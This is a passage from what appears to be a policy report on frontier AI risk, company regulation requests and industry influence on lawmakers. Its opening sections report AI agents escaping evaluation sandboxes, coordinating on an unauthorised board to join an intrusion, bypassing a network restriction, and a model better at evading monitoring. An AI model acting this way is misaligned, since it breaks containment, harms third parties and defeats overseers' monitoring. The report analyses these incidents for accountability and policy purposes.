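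The companies' own testing produced stronger evidence of failure that summer. OpenAI's models reached the open internet and took part in intrusions affecting Hugging Face (Tom's Guide, *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok*, 2026). The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, during an evaluation of the models' hacking abilities. In August, the evaluation organisation METR reported that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would be scored.

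On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. It later put the number of models at four in its prospectus.

Developers run such evaluations expecting the models to attack only practice targets. OpenAI's isolation failed when the agents found ways to communicate and reach the outside world. Anthropic's description points more towards human error in setting up the tests. A stronger barrier would help in OpenAI's case, but Anthropic also needed a reliable way to check that the barrier was in place. It had needed a similar check for its bioweapon classifiers, which had not run on contractors' chats and so gave no protection there, however well they performed in tests.

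The companies were also slow to detect the attacks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it on 16 July, and OpenAI established four days later that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic made its disclosure more than three months after the first of its misconfigured evaluations. If a company can take this long to discover that its models have attacked someone, a lack of known incidents is weak evidence that its containment works.

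In April, Barrett and colleagues had warned against assuming that oversight designed for human employees would work for AI, because AI systems can act faster, at greater scale and in ways that go wrong together. They were writing about Gemini, so the attack on Hugging Face does not show that their criticism of DeepMind's safety case was correct. But it supports their broader warning, because 700 human employees would be very unlikely to join the same break-in spontaneously.

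Both companies halted some of their work after the incidents, which suggests that neither regarded them as trivial. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. These steps did not solve the problem at OpenAI, where on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then extended its pause to most other work in which its most capable models used tools.

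### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra can seem safer or more dangerous than earlier models, depending on which results are cited. When OpenAI reran GAO's requests, Astra refused the prompts behind the three responses that had fallen short of OpenAI's policies, and it generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives. According to Tom's Guide, a spokesperson cited the GPT-6 family when telling ABC News that the company had made "considerable safety improvements" since GAO's tests. But Astra was also better at avoiding monitoring, as Axios had reported.

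Both accounts can be accurate because they concern different dangers. Refusing to help a would-be bomber reduces misuse by customers. Monitoring helps a developer notice when the model itself does something it shouldn't, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Better refusals don't make up for a loss of monitoring. A company that reported only the better refusals would leave out what a legislator worried about loss of control most needs to know.

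The evidence that Astra's refusals improved is also limited. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and IBTimes UK noted that GAO's report contained no independent verification of it. Rerunning old requests shows whether a new model resists attempts that worked on its predecessor, but not whether it resists someone who changes approach after a refusal, as a real attacker would. A better test would give outside investigators another 12 hours with Astra and let them start again.

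A new version of a model may be less safe than the last. OpenAI said that the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra refused too few requests. The company's tests caught the problem before customers could use the model, which is good evidence that testing before release can work. The case is also a reason to ask for new test results with each model, especially when a company responds to a bad result by saying that it has since released a better model.

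## Do the rules the companies ask for match the risks they describe?

OpenAI and Anthropic have warned of catastrophe since 2023, but the rules they want from governments have changed. Both asked for strict controls in 2023 and much lighter ones in 2025. In 2026 they both asked for mandatory national rules, but only Anthropic clearly said that year that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model.

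### From licences to transparency

Six days after Altman suggested to the Senate that the government license the most powerful models, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) went further and proposed an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The authority would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. OpenAI also suggested a limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year. It justified these proposals by "the possibility of existential risk", so the rules it asked for matched the risk it described. But they would have placed little burden on OpenAI at the time, because the company said the authority would be needed "eventually" and that the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies.

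Amodei asked the Senate that July for compulsory safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders.

By 2025 a new administration wanted fewer rules, and the companies were asking for less regulation than before. In March, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan, and none of them asked for licensing. OpenAI wanted relief from state AI laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to build up its capacity to test models for national security risks and to tighten controls on chip exports.

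Anthropic opposed a Republican plan to stop states regulating AI for ten years. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei called the plan "far too blunt an instrument". He proposed instead a federal standard that would make developers adopt testing policies and publish them. The public would learn about a dangerous model under this standard, but the standard would not give anyone the power to block it.

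The mismatch was wider at OpenAI. In November 2025 it warned that superintelligence could be catastrophic and that "no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to control them. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) reported that the company recommended that laboratories agree on shared safety principles and that public oversight increase as AI becomes more capable. Two years earlier, when its models were much weaker, OpenAI had asked for inspectors with legal powers.

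Amodei has since written that Anthropic settled for so little because policymakers would hardly consider regulating the industry and nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. He described transparency laws and similar measures as "not enough". If his explanation is right, a company's requests are a poor guide to how worried it is, because they also reflect what it thinks policymakers will accept.

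### Mandatory rules in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026. Anthropic wanted qualified outsiders to test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Under the plan, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aircraft must pass inspection before they fly. Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that President Trump had just ordered a voluntary system for examining models before release, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, argued that testing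 should be compulsory.

In a policy blueprint, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors, as potentially the decade's most consequential frontier safety issue. In the same document, it asked for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal agency to which developers submit models voluntarily. But it said the agency should "recommend mitigations — not … approve or block deployments" (quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*), so a developer whose model failed the tests could apparently have released it anyway. OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

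On 9 September OpenAI went further. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the United States needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", as quoted in Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The company said voluntary commitments were no longer adequate and urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December. It admitted that it had declined to endorse some of these measures in the past, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. It also backed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against.

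OpenAI asked for common testing standards, independent assessment and incident reporting. Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) also lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requests. A gate could mean that a developer must pass an evaluation before release, or only that it must carry one out. Endorsing a particular federal bill might have settled this, but OpenAI did not do so, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

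OpenAI was still vague about enforcement at the end of November. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But it didn't name a body to which developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards.

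### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that the industry should improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was already speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

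His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI soon followed.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would need government help because they might otherwise be illegal.
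- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Assessing training addresses a weakness of ordinary testing, which usually starts once a model exists. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the state and have legal powers, while Anthropic invited its evaluators in. The tasks he gave the evaluators did not include stopping a dangerous training run.

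The only step Anthropic took alone was therefore much weaker than the warning. Amodei defended it by saying that "passing laws can take time", so companies should set voluntary standards alongside legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Voluntary standards are reasonable if the danger is months away, but they make the quality of the evaluators' access very important. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that by late November the companies had given evaluators useful access, but less than an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets.

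On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Authorities could stop the training, internal use or release. After a large gain in capability, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one.

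Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to require. A company that believed in the longer wait might still fear falling behind competitors if it alone adopted it. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready.

Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. If other countries are the only obstacle, his estimated 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe would seem to favour a pause that included them. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support one. Amodei has so far answered that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, the claim his critics most doubt.

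| Date | Company | Request | Could a public authority stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | International inspectorate | Yes, above a threshold |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Federal transparency standard | No |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Shared principles and oversight that grows with capability | Not specified |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Compulsory CAISI testing and limits on state laws | No |
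| June 2026 | Anthropic | Compulsory outside testing | Yes |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory national rules, with evaluation before release | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and waiting periods | Yes, including during training |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Limits on superintelligence and capability thresholds | Not specified |

### The White House accord

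On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It created no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The one-page document asks each company for four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking
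- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The third layer resembles Amodei's proposal, and he welcomed it. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

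OpenAI signed the voluntary accord less than three weeks after saying that voluntary commitments were inadequate. Signing it didn't contradict that statement, since a company can accept a weak agreement while asking for a stronger law. Citing the accord as a reason not to legislate would have contradicted it.

Conrad Stosz, who used to run CAISI, told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators, rather than calling for more oversight from the agency best equipped to provide it. The story ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. His description fits the companies' September pledges, but in June OpenAI had asked for mandatory CAISI testing of its most capable models. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation group that has tested models for several of these companies, and even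 he found it unclear what "embedded" would mean in practice.

### Who is paying for the campaigns

Political spending is a useful check on policy statements because it costs money and sometimes supports the opposite policy. The largest AI campaign group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates). It favours light regulation, wants federal law to override state AI laws, and has received over $140 million since August 2025.

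Most of the network's known money comes from investors and executives. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million in 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. By late October the network had spent nearly $35 million on that year's congressional campaigns. The most it spent on any candidate was $8.16 million to oppose Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

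In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, part of a network that two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, set up to counter Leading the Future. Meta has also put tens of millions of dollars of company money into its own super PACs to support candidates friendly to the industry.

Brockman's donation was not OpenAI's, so critics shouldn't treat it as company policy. But the two are not entirely separate. Lehane, OpenAI's strategist, held talks with Andreessen Horowitz before Leading the Future began, and has advised Brockman on his political spending. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) pointed out that Lehane was promoting a state-by-state route to regulation, which he called "reverse federalism", while Leading the Future, a super PAC partly funded by Brockman, OpenAI's president, was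 trying to override the states. A legislator who heard OpenAI ask for strict rules would have good reason to ask which effort its leaders expected to succeed.

### Four explanations and what they predict

People who follow the companies mostly explain their requests in one of four ways. The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

- **Sincere concern.** Requests should grow stricter as evidence of danger grows, and companies should accept some costs before anyone forces them to.
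- **Protection from competitors.** Companies should favour rules that are harder for smaller rivals or open models to meet, and should want a slowdown most when they are ahead.
- **Investor appeal.** Warnings should peak before share sales, and requests should do little harm to growth.
- **Avoiding stricter rules.** Companies should support regulation only when it already looks likely, then favour voluntary schemes or weak federal laws that displace stronger ones.

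Critics close to the White House prefer the second explanation, saying that the companies want rules that raise costs for smaller competitors. The details of the requests are mostly evidence against that claim. Anthropic's June proposal covered only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. OpenAI also wanted to exempt small developers and said the rules should not restrict open models.

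A coordinated slowdown could still protect the leading companies from one another. Amodei wrote that it would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a benefit that appeals more to companies that are ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote this. Karpf accepted that the concern might be genuine, but did not think the industry should regulate itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought other companies would struggle to catch up with the two leaders. Elon Musk also supported the plan, which does not fit the theory that companies favor a slowdown to protect their lead, because his company was behind.

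Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors. He thought the largest companies were using safety to build a "moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet. A moat of that kind doesn't depend on regulation, so exempting small companies from the rules doesn't refute him. The timing partly fits his explanation, since Amodei published his first essay about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. But Amodei had asked for mandatory testing in 2023, and he made his strictest proposals eleven days after the listing. Those proposals came too soon after the listing to show whether Anthropic will keep making them when they cost shareholders money.

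A sincere safety essay can also advertise a product. In his November essay, Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had sped this up. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News.

The fourth explanation fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic. In 2025 and again in June 2026, OpenAI wanted federal law to override state laws. It asked for mandatory rules only when lawmakers were already discussing them, on the same day that Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack. But the attack was also new evidence of danger, and a sincerely worried company might have changed its mind at the same time, so the timing can't show which explanation is right.

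Anthropic's position on other laws is much harder to explain as an attempt to avoid stricter rules. Amodei wants any federal bill to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. A company trying to avoid stricter rules would normally trade its support for protection from state laws or liability.

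A company risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* observed that companies can float sweeping ideas that go nowhere "and still claim they warned Washington". Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, fears that all the talk will dissipate the political will to act. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, which should make it riskier for the companies to repeat their requests. Supporting a specific bill, including its penalties, would be better evidence of sincerity than another list of principles.

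Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that already exist, such as military uses of AI. Both companies' main proposals leave out military use, which supports her criticism. The proposals support it less on hacking, since both companies want rules on cybersecurity and incident reporting.

Anthropic replied to the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Amodei's record since 2023 supports this, although Anthropic asked for much less in 2025. He has written that the company called for regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to its pause in training and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The pause was expensive, so it is better evidence of concern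 than any of OpenAI's policy papers, but it doesn't show what OpenAI wants from regulators.

### Safety work as a way to avert oversight

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use protective technology to influence the law in two ways. A company can use encryption or synthetic data to place its handling of data outside existing privacy rules. It can also promote its own evaluations, alignment techniques and open model releases as the answer to safety concerns, which steers regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The protections may be real, but Yew and Judge argue that they can also shape oversight, and that describing them as safety measures makes that influence harder to see.

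The White House accord fits the argument closely, because the companies will develop the standards, hire the auditors and report to their own boards, and the government has accepted this in place of regulation. OpenAI's suggestion that perplexity should help define capability thresholds also fits, because a developer would be supplying the measure that a regulator uses to judge it. A regulator might have good reasons to adopt that measure, but it would need enough expertise of its own to be able to reject it.

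In 2026, Anthropic used the dangerous abilities of its Mythos model to argue for mandatory testing and government power to block releases. OpenAI cited AI's growing role in its own development as a reason voluntary commitments were no longer enough. Both companies used technical findings to ask for oversight, which is evidence against the stronger claim that safety work always serves to keep the government out.

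Yew and Judge could answer that a mandatory rule may still leave the industry in control, for instance if the law requires an audit but lets the company choose the auditor and the test. This argument is strong against OpenAI's September proposals, which left much of this unspecified. It is weaker against Anthropic's November principles, under which the government would conduct the audits or authorise the auditors, and could halt training. Anthropic is not yet subject to such a law, and it can still change its current arrangement with its evaluators.

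## Who gives lawmakers their information about AI risk?

Lawmakers depend heavily on AI companies for information about AI risk, because the companies hold the models, most of the test results and much of the expertise. Industry has been prominent in American hearings and state committees, where participants have often assumed that nobody can stop or slow AI. But in written comments to federal agencies, businesses cite less evidence than most other organisations. Nobody has yet shown that the companies' influence amounts to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry at the public's expense.

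### The developers' advantage

Outsiders usually have to learn what an unreleased model can do from its developer or, as with the models that alarmed staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, from anonymous employees. Even the UK's AI Security Institute depends on the companies for access.

Independent experts are also scarce. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, report that a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or received money from them. They also criticise a paper that called for evidence-based AI policy because it did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research. Past ties to industry don't make a professor's advice wrong, but they are so common that legislators have a harder time finding a second opinion from someone without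 them.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that this dependence is a reason to pass fewer laws about specific technologies, since large companies will probably shape them. He would rely mostly on general law, such as liability for causing harm. Courts have an advantage here because people who sue a company can often force it to hand over documents. But they usually sue after the harm has happened, so lawsuits are little use against a catastrophe.

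Researchers use the term "information capture" in two ways. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used it to describe well-resourced companies gaining an advantage over everyone else by flooding regulators with technical material. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it more broadly, for any way an industry shapes what policymakers know, including withholding information and steering discussion towards certain problems. Only the broader definition could cover a company that tells a regulator almost nothing.

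### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, in which 21 witnesses, including Altman, Amodei and Toner, gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped short passages of testimony into themes, looking for ideas about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but the paper's list of witnesses is more mixed. Eight worked for technology companies and had no other listed role. Five more had a past or partial connection to the industry, including Gary Marcus, Helen Toner and William Saunders, who came to criticise it or warn about it. The others were four academics, three people from media organisations and New Hampshire's secretary of state.

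Leach found three assumptions that industry witnesses often made and senators accepted:

- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies that build it are advancing the nation's interests and values.

Claims about benefits sometimes became stronger as people repeated them. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems couldn't do so. At the next hearing, Senator Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. He had also dropped a condition from a warning, Amodei's forecast about biological weapons. One of the boldest claims about benefits came from an academic, Stuart Russell, who valued artificial general intelligence at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach calculates that this is about 222 times the value of the US stock market.

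The belief that AI is inevitable made a pause seem unrealistic. Blumenthal said of the experts who wanted one, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI development to a gold rush. Two of the witnesses at that hearing, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Appeals to American values also narrowed the options. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned senators against adopting China's "state-driven" approach to regulation. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. Given these arguments, a senator who proposed limits on AI development could seem to be holding back cures, attempting the impossible and copying China.

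Leach finds it contradictory for companies to describe AI as unstoppable and also warn that strict rules would stall it. The companies could reply that American rules would stall American companies while others carried on. That position is consistent, but it is a concern about competition, which an international agreement might address.

Leach shows that senators and executives shared these assumptions, but offers much less evidence that the senators got them from the executives. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker, whom Leach also cites, had already used the metaphor at the first. Senator Chris Coons also raised his concerns about Chinese AI at the first hearing, long before Gupta testified at the fifth. The senators could have heard these ideas from lobbyists before the hearings, but they could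 also have read them in a newspaper.

Some testimony also doesn't fit Leach's account. Altman suggested licensing powerful models, and Amodei accepted that safety tests might have to slow development. Leach interpreted the material alone, looked for ideas that favoured the industry, and did not count how often witnesses or senators challenged them, so another researcher might have found more disagreement in the same 15 hours.

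### What state committees wrote

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that the 18 state AI committees with published reports also generally treated AI as unavoidable and rarely considered slowing or refusing its adoption. These committees investigate AI and recommend policies to legislators or governors. New Jersey's committee thought waiting to understand generative AI better was a mistake because the learning curve was "too steep to allow delay".

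The reports also discussed benefits in more depth than risks. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each report on nine areas, giving no points if it didn't mention benefits in that area, one for a brief mention and two for a substantial discussion. They scored risks the same way. Across all the reports, an area could get up to 36 points for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services got 30 points for benefits and 21 for risks, and health got 23 and 17. No report mentioned any risks in agriculture.

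Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that "industry voices carried disproportionate weight". Their strongest evidence is about who took part. Of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google as well as government officials. But the researchers did not interview committee members or trace particular recommendations back to companies.

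The committees' own goals could also explain why they emphasised benefits. Eleven of the 18 had economic growth as a goal, and ten wanted to improve government operations with AI. A committee looking for economic opportunities will probably find some, whoever advises it. Migineishvili and colleagues also cite research showing that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. Those states may already have been keener to regulate, but the finding is some evidence against the view that industry controlled the committees.

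These reports contained little about the developers' gravest warnings. None of the 18 discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, although 48% of the documents in a large research catalogue of AI risks did. About one report in six mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research documents. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, because the catalogue includes only documents chosen for their treatment of risk. Still, nearly all the reports date from 2023 to 2025, when executives were already warning Congress about biological weapons. If industry did shape the reports, its optimism seems to have influenced them much more than its warnings did.

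### Written comments to federal agencies

When a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can send it a written comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it makes a final rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found that companies' comments contained less technical evidence than those from other organisations. This suggests that companies are not flooding regulators with technical evidence.

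Researchers collected comments from 40 dockets (the files for proposed rules or requests for information) at ten agencies. They excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations from each one. When checked against hand-labelled documents, about four in five of the extracted citations were correct.

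Longer comments usually contain more citations, so a simple count would favour groups that write more. Tran and colleagues used a regression to estimate how many citations each group would include at the same comment length, adjusting for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The estimates below multiply that figure by each group's citation ratio relative to business.

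| Commenter | Citations compared with business | Citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 times | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 times | 9.6 |

The differences among the last four groups are too uncertain to rank them. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave legal arguments to their trade associations, in which case the business figure understates how much legal material the industry as a whole submits.

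Commenters often cited their own work, and businesses were not the only ones to do so. Thirty-eight commenters made 55% of these self-citations, including 13 civil society organisations and ten businesses. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. They think the danger lies more with a few organisations that repeatedly cite themselves than with industry as a whole.

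That is fairly good evidence against flooding, at least in this setting, but much weaker evidence against the broader kind of information capture, because a citation count doesn't measure how much a company knows or holds back. A developer could tell an agency about unpublished tests that nobody else could check, without citing anything. It could also withhold those tests and cite a few websites. The category "business" covers every kind of company, so the results may not hold for frontier developers.

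Tran and colleagues also couldn't measure whether the evidence influenced regulators, since many of the dockets haven't led to rules. Earlier research suggests that citations are a poor guide to who influences the rules. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But other studies that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. In a study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

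Comments are also the most public part of the process. Companies can also try to influence an agency by hiring lobbyists, testifying, speaking to journalists or asking for private meetings, and Tran and colleagues' data cover none of these.

### Influence outside the public record

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 to learn about less visible industry influence. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were American, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

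| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer discussion towards certain problems and solutions |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research and supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold important facts or publicise favourable ones |
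| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives because of their expertise or prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence journalists, who influence policymakers |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money or speaking invitations give officials a reason to be helpful |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies submit more material than officials can assess |

Information overload, which is close to Wagner's idea of flooding, came up in only one interview. This fits what Tran and colleagues found in the comments and suggests that withholding information is the greater concern. One interviewee gave the example of GPT-4, about which OpenAI published less than it had about earlier models.

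Companies can set the agenda even when everything they say is true. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", and compared this to debating the armed forces using their own statistics. Other interviewees thought Anthropic's safety framework and the White House commitments had helped set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful, since a company's voluntary practice can be a sensible starting point for a law.

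The table shows in how many interviews each channel was raised as important, but it doesn't measure how much the channel changed policy. Giving interviewees a list may have prompted some of their answers, and company lobbyists might have disputed them. But private influence leaves few records, so people who have watched it closely are among the better sources available.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they describe the companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles published around major international AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The university compares the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles can show that companies used these methods,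 but they are much weaker evidence that a law would have been different without them.

Others doubt that technology companies are the main danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that these companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies could all try to sway an AI regulator. This answers the common accusation that AI companies want regulation to protect them from rivals, but not the concern of most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, who were more worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

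### What would prove capture

Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured in early 2024. Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A policy that matches a company's wishes may meet neither condition. For example, a law requiring outside tests of frontier models would give Anthropic something it asked for in June 2026, but the public might also benefit, and legislators might have passed it even if Anthropic hadn't asked.

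The public interest is hard to define here. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but others, such as innovation and privacy, had much less support and can conflict. Someone alleging capture therefore has to say which goal a policy damages and why that goal should come first, or the allegation may be little more than disagreement with the policy.

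Proving that AI companies influenced officials requires evidence of what the officials would have done otherwise. The White House accord, for example, lacks a government-appointed auditor, which suits the companies, but President Trump was already hostile to regulation and may not have needed persuading. The case for influence would be much stronger if an early draft included a government auditor, records showed the companies objecting, and a later draft left the auditor out. Evidence that officials had an independent reason for the change would weaken that case.

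A decision not to regulate is harder to investigate because there may be no drafts to compare. The most useful evidence would be a difference between what a company said publicly and what it asked for in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. American lobbying disclosures don't cover what lobbyists said, so they are little help in checking this for a particular company.

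## Does the way a risk is described change what lawmakers do?

State legislators' offices are more likely to follow up on an email about AI if it contains a story or expert facts, but it seems to matter little whether the email is about ethics or economic competition. How a problem is described may also affect whether an AI bill wins support from both parties, but the evidence comes from a few cases in which the bills changed along with the arguments. No published experiment appears to have tested whether describing a risk differently changes how legislators vote on AI. Experiments on the public have found no consistent sign that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, but legislatures could neglect those harms even if the public doesn't.

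### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, an AI think tank invited every state legislator in the United States to a webinar on AI policy. The invitations were part of an experiment. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, randomly assigned more than 7,300 legislative offices to receive one of six emails. Each email contained one of three things:

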